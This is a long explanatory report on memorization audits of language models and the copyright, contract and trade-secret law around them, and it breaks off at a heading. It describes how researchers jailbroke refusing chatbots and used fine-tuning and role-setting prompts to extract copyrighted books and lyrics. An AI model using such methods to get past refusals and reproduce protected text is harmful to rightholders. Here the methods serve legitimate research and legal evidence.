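# Legal room for outside researchers to extract training data and audit AI models for memorization

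## How a memorization audit works and where the law applies

In a memorization audit, people outside an AI company try to find out what text the company trained a model on by getting the model to reproduce some of it. Machine learning researchers studied the technique for years before copyright lawyers took an interest. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, a growing number of which concern the models' outputs. The audit itself also raises a copyright question, because to show that a company trained on a novel, the auditor has to copy the novel, prompt the model for it and keep what comes back. Whether a researcher may do these things depends on copyright law, the researcher's contract with the AI company and several other bodies of law, and the answer varies by country.

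### Memorization and extraction

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Given some words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, the system selects a token, adds it to the end and repeats. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A prediction like this doesn't have to come from any single document.

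Sometimes a model's probabilities strongly favor one particular text. When Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", one token was far more likely than the rest at every step, and together these tokens spelled out the opening of the first Harry Potter book. This is called memorization, which means that the model's weights store specific training data in a recoverable form. The term does not imply human-like memory, and the data is not stored like a file on a disk. Even the engineers who built a model typically cannot tell which texts it has memorized or where in the weights a given chapter is stored, so researchers study memorization through the model's outputs.

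Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training data word for word or nearly so. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A model can memorize a text that no prompt brings out, so a failed extraction is no evidence that the developer left the text out of the training data (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*). A successful extraction does imply that the text was there, provided that the match is too long to be a coincidence and the auditor did not supply the text in the prompt for the model to copy. An audit can therefore show that a company used a book it denies using, but not that a company didn't use one.

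How much an auditor can do also depends on how the company released the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, choose how it selects tokens and see their probabilities. People can use a production model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, only through a company's app or programming interface. The company adds software that processes prompts and filters outputs, so the model may have memorized a passage that its users never see. An auditor of a production model works only with text, through an account that the company can close and under terms that the company wrote.

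### Why outsiders resort to extraction

Auditors need such an indirect method because companies mostly neither publish their training data nor say whether it includes a given book. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose and found an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the index had changed many of its criteria and added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years did worse the second time.

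Laws in the European Union and California now require descriptions of training datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such descriptions from "membership access", a yes-or-no answer on whether a dataset includes a given document. An auditor asking about one novel needs that answer, and the required descriptions don't necessarily provide it.

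In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 and a further year for older models, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider must list its main datasets and the internet domains from which it scraped the most content, but need not name specific works. The EU's AI Office may fine a provider for a deficient summary, but it does not check whether a particular work went into the training data.

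Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in January 2026, none from a major provider. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had counted 39, with about 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab found most of the summaries vague. No provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains, and most providers that cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not say which version they used.

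California's AB 2013 likewise requires high-level summaries of training data but not a searchable list of works (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law in a federal appeals court, which had not ruled by 28 November 2026.

Even if every company filed a full and candid description, Shen and colleagues argue, outsiders would have trouble checking it because much of what it covers leaves no trace in a model's behavior. Prompting a model will not reveal whether a company bought a licence for a book or asked for the author's consent. Extraction tests only whether the text was in the training data, but an outsider can do it without the company's cooperation.

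### A worked example: one novel and one chatbot

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a company trained its proprietary chatbot on a particular copyrighted novel. The team has an ordinary paid account and has not asked the copyright owner or the company for permission.

The closest real counterpart to the imaginary team's audit is *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which follows much the same five steps. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, tested four production models from 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. They recovered nearly all of a few books and little or nothing of most.

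**Step 1: the reference copy.** The team makes its own digital copy of the novel so that software can later compare the model's output with it. The team might scan a paperback, convert an e-book or take the text from an existing collection. Each method copies the whole work, which is the act that copyright law most plainly reserves to the owner. Lawyers call this reproduction, meaning the copying of all or part of a work in any form. The source also matters, because an e-book may carry an access control, a technical lock that the law forbids people to bypass. Ahmed and colleagues took their texts from Books3, a corpus of books that had circulated by torrent since 2020, and kept them on a university computing cluster only for research.

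**Step 2: the opening passage.** The team sends the model the novel's first sentence or two and asks it to continue exactly as the original does. In the real study, the researchers supplied no other text from the book in their main runs. The copyright owner has little at stake in a sentence or two, though even this is a copy of part of the work. The company first becomes involved at this step because the request runs through its service, and the terms the team accepted when it opened the account may forbid the attempt. Some models refuse such requests.

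**Step 3: the continuation.** If the model complies, the team receives text and repeatedly asks for more. Ahmed and colleagues often sent hundreds of requests for a single book. Money is not much of an obstacle, since a run of continuation requests cost between 16 cents and about $135 for the four books whose costs they itemize. Where the output matches the novel, it is a new copy of part of the novel, and it is debatable whether the team or the company made it. The company may also complain that the team is extracting information about training data that it treats as a trade secret.

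**Step 4: storage and comparison.** The team saves the output, and software compares it with the reference copy. Ahmed and colleagues counted the words that the model returned in long, nearly exact runs in the right order, then divided that count by the length of the book. Saving the output is another act of reproduction. The comparison, by contrast, is an automated analysis that yields information about a text, and it is the reason exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) are relevant. A sound audit also tests the procedure on text that the model cannot have seen, which requires more copying. For this test, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. That novel is in copyright like the others.

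**Step 5: publication.** The team publishes its figures and shares its transcripts so that others can check them. Copyright in a novel does not cover a figure for how much of it the model reproduced, because the figure contains none of the novelist's prose. A transcript may contain whole chapters, and the copyright owner may be entitled to stop the team from sharing it, even if every earlier copy was lawful. Without transcripts, though, readers have to take the team's word for the figures. As a compromise, Ahmed and colleagues printed short excerpts from novels in copyright and released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. They also told the four companies about their results and waited 90 days before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. Notice gives a company time to respond, but it is not consent,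 and the company may still object that publication reveals its secrets or breaks its terms.

### Two possible opponents

The team could therefore face a claim from the novel's copyright owner or from the company that runs the model, and the two claims would have almost nothing in common.

The copyright owner, who may be the author or a publisher, can object to the copies made during the audit and to the sharing of the transcripts. But an owner who suspects an AI company of using a novel without permission may well welcome an audit. Cooper reports that actual and prospective plaintiffs in copyright suits have been asking about a study of this type because they hope to cite it. If an owner does worry, it is likely to be about market substitution, the chance that people will use a copy instead of buying the book. A complete transcript posted online might lead to that, but a reference copy on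 a locked university server is very unlikely to. Still, an owner's goodwill gives the team no legal protection if the owner later objects.

The company normally has no rights in the novel, so it cannot sue over copying it. It can invoke its contract with the user, the laws against circumventing technical protections or entering computer systems without authority, and trade secret law. It also has a stronger motive than the novel's owner to act against an audit. Ahmed and colleagues observe that in two US rulings on the training of language models, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. A successful audit provides such evidence. The company's appeal to secrecy is still more than a pretext, since the European Commission designed its template to keep commercially sensitive details about data sources confidential.

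A defence against one of these opponents usually does not work against the other. Copyright exceptions are a defence to the owner's claim, but they do not by themselves excuse a breach of the company's terms. That changes if the legislature has added a contract override rule, which makes contract terms unenforceable where they take away a statutory exception. The division is less clear at step 1, where a publisher or an e-book seller may also rely on an access control or licence terms, but it holds fairly well for the steps that involve the model.

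### What a copyright exception is

In most countries, copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the right to reproduce it. An exception lets someone else do something covered by these rights without the owner's permission. Because exceptions limit owners' rights, legislators tend to attach conditions to them. The conditions that matter most to an auditor concern the purpose of the use, who the user is, and the user's access to the work.

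Copyright exceptions permit copying for analysis or research because the copier wants information from the text rather than a free book to read. This justification does not cover other uses of the same file. Legislatures also limit who can use an exception, depending on how much they trust different groups or want to help them. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining (TDM) for research, while Article 4 allows anyone to copy works for TDM unless the rightholder has opted out. A university team may be able to use Article 3, but a freelance journalist making the same copy for the same reason would ordinarily have to rely on Article 4, which does not apply if the rightholder has opted out.

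Another condition is lawful access, which means that the person mining a work must have been entitled to access it. An exception with this condition allows researchers to copy a book they were already entitled to read, but does not give them a right to obtain it. The law may therefore treat a team that scans a purchased paperback differently from one that downloads a pirated file, even if both run the same software on the same text.

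The United States relies on fair use, a defence to infringement that judges apply case by case, whereas the EU directive sets out conditions in advance. Fair use can therefore cover uses that no legislature foresaw, but a research team may not know for certain whether its work was legal until it has been sued and a court has ruled.

An exception, whatever its form, covers particular acts, so it may not cover everything done in a worthy project. A rule that allows the reference copy at step 1 may not extend to the transcripts at step 5, even though the same people made both for the same audit.

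## What extracted text proves about training data

A memorization audit is informative only if the auditors can tell memorized passages from coincidental matches. Any two English novels share many short phrases, so software that compares a chatbot's output with a novel will find some matches even if the company never trained the chatbot on that novel.

### How long a match has to be

Researchers rely mainly on the length of a match to distinguish memorization from coincidence. Cooper gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 words. Each extra word multiplies the possible continuations, so the chance of a coincidental match falls very quickly. Suppose that a model that was not trained on a novel still predicts each next token of it correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. It would get five tokens in a row right about once in 32 attempts, and 50 in a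 row about once in a quadrillion. At that length, memorization is the only plausible explanation, and a model can memorize only text that was in its training data.

In the standard laboratory test, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The choice of 50 is a convention. Researchers who run this test often know what the training data contained, but an auditor of a production model doesn't, and so must rely entirely on the length of the match to show that the text was in the training data.

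Cooper warns of two main sources of false positives. The first is predictable language. Any fluent model will eventually write "two cups on the table", so a match with a novel containing those words isn't evidence that the model was trained on the novel. The second is quotation, which can make even longer passages misleading. If a character recites a psalm and the model produces the psalm, the auditor has learned only that the psalm was in the training data.

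The text can also come from the auditor's own prompt. If a prompt includes the first line of a novel and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will do so whether or not it was trained on the book. Leaks from the prompt can be much harder to spot, such as when it describes a scene in enough detail for the model to reconstruct some of the author's wording. A chatbot that can search the web might also copy a passage from a page it has just opened, so auditors have to keep such tools switched off.

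The usual safeguard is a negative control, in which the auditor runs the same procedure on text the model cannot have seen. Anything "extracted" from that text is a false positive, and the auditor can judge the other results against this baseline. Memorization researchers accept that strict thresholds will miss some real cases, because they consider a false claim of memorization the worse error.

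### Whole books from an open-weight model

The clearest results come from open-weight models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested 50 books on 17 such models. Because they could read the models' probabilities directly, they could calculate how likely a model was to produce a given passage instead of generating text until it appeared.

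Researchers found that even the largest models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely. Given a short opening prompt, it produced the entire first Harry Potter book, more than 300 pages, nearly word for word. The method involved no randomness, so anyone who repeats the run with the same settings should get the same text.

The Llama model in that experiment had not gone through the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. It continued whatever text it received and had not been trained to refuse requests. The experiment therefore did not show whether anyone could also extract training text from a commercial chatbot.

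### The test of four production models

Ahmed and colleagues studied this question in August and September 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used eleven books still in copyright, including *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *Beloved* and *The Hunger Games*. Gemini and Grok complied with requests to continue a book from its opening. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to jailbreak them.

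A chatbot's version of a book tends to contain small slips, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates a changed word without counting chance matches. They called it near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the book

To find long matching passages, software first looks for exact runs of words that appear in the same order in the output and the book. It joins neighbouring runs with no more than two unmatched words between them and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The words in the gaps never count toward the total.

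For example, the output might contain three matches to a novel of 80,000 words. The first is a passage of 2,670 words. The second is a run of 60 matching words, one wrong word, and a run of 70 more, which the software joins into a passage of 130. The third is a run of 45 words with no other match nearby. The 45-word run passes the first cut but not the second, so the total is 2,670 + 130 = 2,800 words, and recall is 2,800 ÷ 80,000, or 3.5%. The discarded run would have passed the ordinary 37-word test on its own. Ahmed and colleagues chose to lose such cases to keep out coincidental matches.

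For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they obtained these results:

| Model | Response to the first request | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | 4.0% | 821 words |

GPT-4.1 produced text from the first chapter and then refused to continue, but the 4% of the book it produced still amounts to about 3,200 words. A near-exact passage of 821 words proves that the book's text was in the training data as firmly as one of 9,070 words does. The percentages indicate how much of a book a user could get out of the model, which courts have more reason to care about than auditors do.

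Most of the other runs recovered 10% or less. The exceptions were mainly Claude's runs, which recovered more than 94% of *1984* and of the two public-domain books, and at least 32% of three more. A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book. It wrote scenes with the right characters and events but in different words. Ahmed and colleagues were right not to count these as extraction, because a model could have learned the plot from reviews and fan sites.

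The table does not rank the companies. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and they mostly reported the best run. They did not claim that one model memorizes more than another. They also chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized them, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary novels. Their control, the novel from July 2025, produced no false positive on any of the four models, but it was only one book.

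Three of the four companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, acknowledged the researchers' notice of 9 September 2025. By late November Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some systems. Companies change and withdraw production models without asking researchers, so others may be unable to repeat an audit even a few months later. All four companies have since moved to newer models, and the figures do not apply to them. Our imaginary team should record the exact version it tested and the dates.

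### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported much more widespread memorization in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 in-copyright books, all of which they had bought. They first fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books that were not part of the fine-tuning. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single word-for-word passages of more than 460 words.

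In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors, so the fine-tuning could not have supplied the extracted text. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels extracted about as much text, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories extracted far less. They concluded that fine-tuning on real books brings out text a model memorized in its original training.

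The 85–90% figure depends on a measure the researchers call book memorization coverage. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and generated 100 outputs from a summary of each excerpt. Software then marked every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book, after removing five-word runs already in the prompt. Coverage is the share of the book's words marked at least once.

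In a September 2026 critique, Cooper, a co-author of both book-extraction studies described above, objects that five words is far below the 37 that researchers in the field require. Cooper also objects that the procedure allows many chances for coincidental matches, because 100 outputs per excerpt add up to roughly 100 times the length of the book, and argues that the prompts leak the book's content. The summaries were about half as long as the excerpts, kept their order and included their characters. In Cooper's invented example, a summary describes Frodo and his companion Sam deciding to go down to a marsh. A model that merely follows this summary could write an eight-word sentence identical to the book's, and the software would not remove it, because the summary never contained five of those words in a row.

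Liu and colleagues' own results show that coverage can be a poor measure of recognizable copying. For Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*, the three models had coverage of 25% to 28%, yet no output contained more than 19 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to expand. Cooper counted 24 such results out of 243, with coverage of 20% to 51% and no match longer than 20 words.

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text. But Cooper disputes the coverage figure and Liu and colleagues' suggestion, based on it, that users could extract copies good enough to replace the originals. Cooper objects that the fragments are scattered among other text, that putting them in order requires a copy of the book, and that the GPT-4o outputs alone probably cost more than $11,000. Whether the copies could replace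 a sale matters for fair use, but an auditor doesn't need to answer that question.

The November 2026 version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not cite Cooper's note, but it does include a breakdown of matches by length, which Cooper had criticized the paper for omitting. In the experiments on other authors' books, where average coverage was 48.5%, more than three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying the two averages suggests that these longer runs covered about 3% of a typical book. When the researchers fine-tuned and tested on the same author, the equivalent figure was below 1%.

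On average, then, the breakdown supports Cooper, but for a few very popular books it supports Liu and colleagues. Matching runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's outputs covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Neither chance nor a summary that leaks the book's wording can explain matches that long covering so much of a book.

The November version also has two tests that bear on false positives. In one, Liu and colleagues compared books with outputs that the models had written for other, unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, even without memorization. This is well below their main results, as they point out, but it is nearly a third of the 35.2% average for the same-author experiments. Because the prompts summarized a different book, the test also cannot detect leakage from a book's own summary, so the real rate of false positives may be higher.

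The other test does address leakage. On average, a summary contained 57% of the proper nouns in its excerpt and 20% of the other significant words. Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries with more overlap led to longer matches, and found almost no relationship across more than 73,000 combinations of excerpt and model. That is good evidence that leakage did not produce the long matches. But Cooper's objection concerned the five-word matches, and the test covers only the longest match for each excerpt. Cooper asked for the whole procedure to be run on books published after the models' training, and neither test does this.

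An auditor who uses this method would do better to report the long passages and omit the coverage figure, because a company's lawyers would first challenge the five-word threshold, and their objection would be reasonable.

### What a long match leaves open

Even a perfect match of several hundred words proves only that those words were in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues limit their claims to the text they recovered, except for the four books they recovered nearly whole. A model may have learned a well-known passage of a novel from reviews, fan sites or study guides that quote it. Liu and colleagues found that books with more Goodreads ratings also had higher coverage, which fits this explanation. The explanation is less likely when the recovered passages come from all over the book, including pages that nobody would think to quote.

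Liu and colleagues also tried to identify the source of the extracted text. They searched two collections of web text, totaling more than eight trillion tokens, for the longest extracted passages. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match there. Since 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books, they saw strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies.

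It is hard to draw that conclusion from the search. When Liu and colleagues ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of those long passages were still missing, so most were on the web in some form. A book's presence in a pirate library also doesn't show that a company took it from there, because nearly every popular book is in such libraries and in bookshops too. Liu and colleagues themselves mention that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude. A scan and a pirated file of the same edition contain the same words, so a model that memorized either one could produce identical output.

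Occasionally the output might reveal the source, for instance if it repeated a misprint found in only one digital copy. Otherwise the team would need the company's records to tell whether the company bought, borrowed or pirated the book.

### When nothing comes back

A failed extraction proves much less. *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, was the only one of the thirteen older books in Ahmed and colleagues' study that none of the four models continued even roughly. It had circulated for years in a collection that AI developers are known to have used. Yet the result was the same for the control novel from 2025, which could hardly have been in the training data.

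Some extraction failures also disappear when the auditor uses more prompts. When GPT-4.1 kept stopping at the end of the first chapter, Ahmed and colleagues restarted from the opening sentence of each later chapter and recovered more text from several books. The model had memorized passages that the main runs never reached. This approach puts more of the book in the prompts and takes more attempts, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the main runs.

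An experiment by Liu and colleagues with Llama 3.1 405B shows how much chatbot training can hide. Meta released the model both before and after that training. Coverage reached 92% in the earlier version, with matching blocks of up to 2,680 words, but fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chatbot version. Fine-tuning raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The exact levels are open to Cooper's objections, but both versions came from the same original training, and an outsider with access only to the chatbot would have seen little sign of the books.

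If the hypothetical team finds no text from the novel, it can report only that its method did not extract the novel from that version of the chatbot.

### Guessing from probabilities

Researchers can also investigate a text that a model will not reproduce by using membership inference, a statistical guess at whether the text was in the training set. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the researcher measures how well the model predicts a passage and compares that score with its scores on similar passages that were not in the training data. An unusually high score suggests that the model was trained on the passage.

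A passage can also score high for other reasons, such as simple or formulaic prose that is easy to predict. The researcher therefore needs comparison texts that were not in the training data but otherwise resemble the novel, and these are hard to find. Newer books are an obvious choice, but they also differ in subject and vocabulary.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text did barely better than random guessing in most of the settings tested. In some cases where a method had appeared to work, the texts the model had seen in training came from a different period than those it hadn't, so the method may only have been telling old text from new.

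Even a better method would sometimes guess wrong. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unseen books would flag about 50 of every 1,000 books a company never used, and the owner of a flagged novel could not tell whether it was one of those 50. With extraction, anyone can compare the output with the book. Most membership inference methods also need the model's probabilities for the text being tested, which an ordinary chatbot account does not provide.

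## Whether a model and its outputs count as copies

A research team needs a copyright exception only for acts that copyright reserves to the owner, so it has to know which parts of an audit are reproductions and who makes them. When a chatbot outputs a page of a novel, there may be a copy in the model's weights, another in the chatbot's reply, and another in the file where the team saves the reply. The company that trained the model made any copy in the weights, and the team makes the saved file. It is less clear who makes the reply, because the team asked for it and the company's system produced it.

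In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether an AI model can itself be a copy. The High Court in London found that Stability AI's image generator was not one. A week later, the Munich Regional Court found that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies. Only the claimant in Munich had evidence of memorization, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

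GEMA, which manages rights for composers, songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled on the case in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics but disagreed about whether the models still contained them.

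GEMA's lawyers gathered their evidence in what was effectively a small memorization audit. They asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first two verses. With GPT-4o, they used custom versions whose settings described the chatbot as an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. They also switched off web search in these versions so it could not look the lyrics up. It still returned them, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly changed, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

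On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA on almost every point. It found that the models had memorized the lyrics, since simple prompts produced them and the songs were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It then held that memorized lyrics in a model's weights are a reproduction under German copyright law, which requires that a work be physically fixed and that people be able to perceive it, if only with technical help. The court found that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even though nobody could identify which numbers made up a given song, and that people could perceive them through the chatbot.

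OpenAI also relied on Germany's version of the general TDM exception. The court accepted that the exception covers preparing training data, which includes copying texts and converting them into machine-readable form, but refused to apply it to the lyrics in the finished model. The court describes text and data mining as evaluating information such as syntactic rules, common terms and semantic relationships, according to a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It reasoned that a model that memorizes whole lyrics goes beyond evaluating them and interferes with the authors' interest in exploiting their work. Meese reports that the court also said a more technology-friendly interpretation "is prohibited in view of the clear wording".

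In lecture slides on the case, the German law professor Achim Förster (2026) lists both Germany's research exception and the general one as covering data preparation but not memorization. On that reading, a university that trained its own model would have no better defence for memorized text than OpenAI had. The ruling offers much less guidance on a university that audits someone else's model. The court objected to copies that remain in a model after the analysis is over, whereas an auditing team makes its reference copy to carry out an analysis.

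The court also held OpenAI liable for the chatbot's replies. It ordered the two companies to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the models and in their outputs, to disclose the extent of the copying and the revenue from it, and to pay damages. Each violation of the order can cost up to €250,000. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

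The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), published after a related ruling in late July 2026, describes it as still under appeal. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December. The regional court saw no need to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, though it noted a pending Hungarian case, *Like Company v Google*. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the Court of Justice has since suggested in that case that Google could be liable for infringing Gemini responses.

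### The case against the ruling

OpenAI's main defence was that its models do not store texts. It said the weights reflect relationships among all the words in the training data, and the model generates each reply anew from those relationships and the user's prompt. OpenAI also argued that "memorization" is only researchers' name for a model's ability to produce text identical to its training data. If so, a chatbot's reply might contain a copy that was never in the weights.

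The court considered it irrelevant whether the model is said to store lyrics or learn patterns, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it", in Taylor Wessing's translation. The same court developed this reasoning on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI model generates music. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which are copies even though the formats discard some detail.

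The comparison works well for memorized text. An MP3 file contains only numbers, from which a player calculates an approximation of the recording. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the whole of the first Harry Potter book from a short prompt. The prompt contained almost none of the text, so the rest must have come from the weights. The comparison fails for most of what a model trains on, because researchers have found no prompt that makes the model reproduce it. But the court's finding concerned only nine songs that GEMA had shown the models could reproduce, and it did not hold that a model is a copy of everything in its training data.

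One of OpenAI's own arguments also fits poorly with the claim that nothing is stored. It told the court that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training data, because training cannot be reversed and no current method makes a model "unlearn" a particular text. This difficulty doesn't prove that the model stores the text, but it would be odd if the model had kept nothing.

OpenAI also complained about the evidence, saying that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times, steered the model by telling it that it was an expert, and still failed to get consistent results. A few chosen prompts can prove that a model has memorized a text, though they would be poor evidence of how often ChatGPT recites lyrics to ordinary users. At the odds calculated earlier for a 50-token match, an auditor who tried a thousand times and reported only the best result would have about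 one chance in a trillion of finding a match by coincidence. Varying replies do not refute memorization either, since chatbots usually select tokens partly at random, and the court rejected that objection too.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, criticizes the Munich ruling on a more technical point. EU law lets member states permit the incidental inclusion of a work in "other material", such as a poster hanging in the background of a film scene. The Munich court held that the larger material must itself be a work. The post objects that the EU directive says "other material", not "other work", and that the French and German versions are equally broad. It argues that a model could qualify if its memorization is unintentional and rare and its main function isn't to reproduce protected works, and it suggests that OpenAI make this argument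 on appeal.

The point about the wording seems right. OpenAI would have more trouble showing that the inclusion is incidental. GEMA quoted OpenAI as calling memorization a "rare bug", but GEMA itself put it at 1% or more of the training data. Even if OpenAI showed this for the weights, it would need a separate argument for the chatbot's replies. A poster in the background of a scene is incidental because the scene is about something else, whereas when a user asks for a song's lyrics and the chatbot supplies them, providing the lyrics is the purpose of the reply.

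### Getty Images v Stability AI

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The photo agency Getty Images accused the model's developer, Stability AI, of training it on Getty's pictures without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. It dropped the claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training happened in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It dropped the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

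That left Getty's claim of secondary infringement. British law forbids people to import, possess or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was such an article because training it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that a file of weights can be an "article" even though it is intangible, but in her view an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, however briefly. An earlier English judge had treated a computer memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures. She had heard that the weights took up 3.44 gigabytes and the training images about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much, so the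 model could not have stored them all.

Despite the difference in size, a model may have stored some of its training images. The experts testified that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and the rest to memorize individual images, mainly ones that occur many times in the training data. But Getty did not claim or offer evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of its pictures, and argued that it did not need to show this. The judge therefore never had to decide whether a model that has memorized a work is an infringing copy of it.

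For this reason the legal scholar Despoina Farmaki thinks the ruling applies to Stable Diffusion and models that behave like it, but not necessarily to models that memorize. Taylor Wessing likewise concludes that the Munich and London courts took comparable approaches and reached different results because the evidence differed. Both courts asked whether the works were in the weights, and only GEMA had shown that they were, so The Freelance goes too far in writing that the Munich court directly contradicted the London one. A company defending itself in England could still cite the London judge's description of the weights as the product of learned patterns, which is close to what OpenAI argued in Munich.

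The London ruling may not stand either. On 16 December 2025, the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She wrote that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published that week. No ruling had been reported by early December.

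If Getty wins, a novel's copyright owner might be able to treat a model as an infringing copy merely because the developer copied the novel during training abroad, and would then have to prove only that the novel was in the training data. If Getty loses, the owner would probably have to prove that the novel is in the weights. Successfully extracting the novel's text from the model would be evidence of either.

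An owner who wants to bring this kind of claim against the company behind a production model faces a further obstacle. The judge accepted that people in Britain who downloaded Stable Diffusion had imported it. Those who used it through Stability's website had not, because the software ran on servers abroad and they never received the model. The hypothetical team's chatbot works the same way. Server location matters in Germany too. OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany, and in the Suno case the infringing copies were in models hosted on German servers, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.

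### Who makes the chatbot's reply

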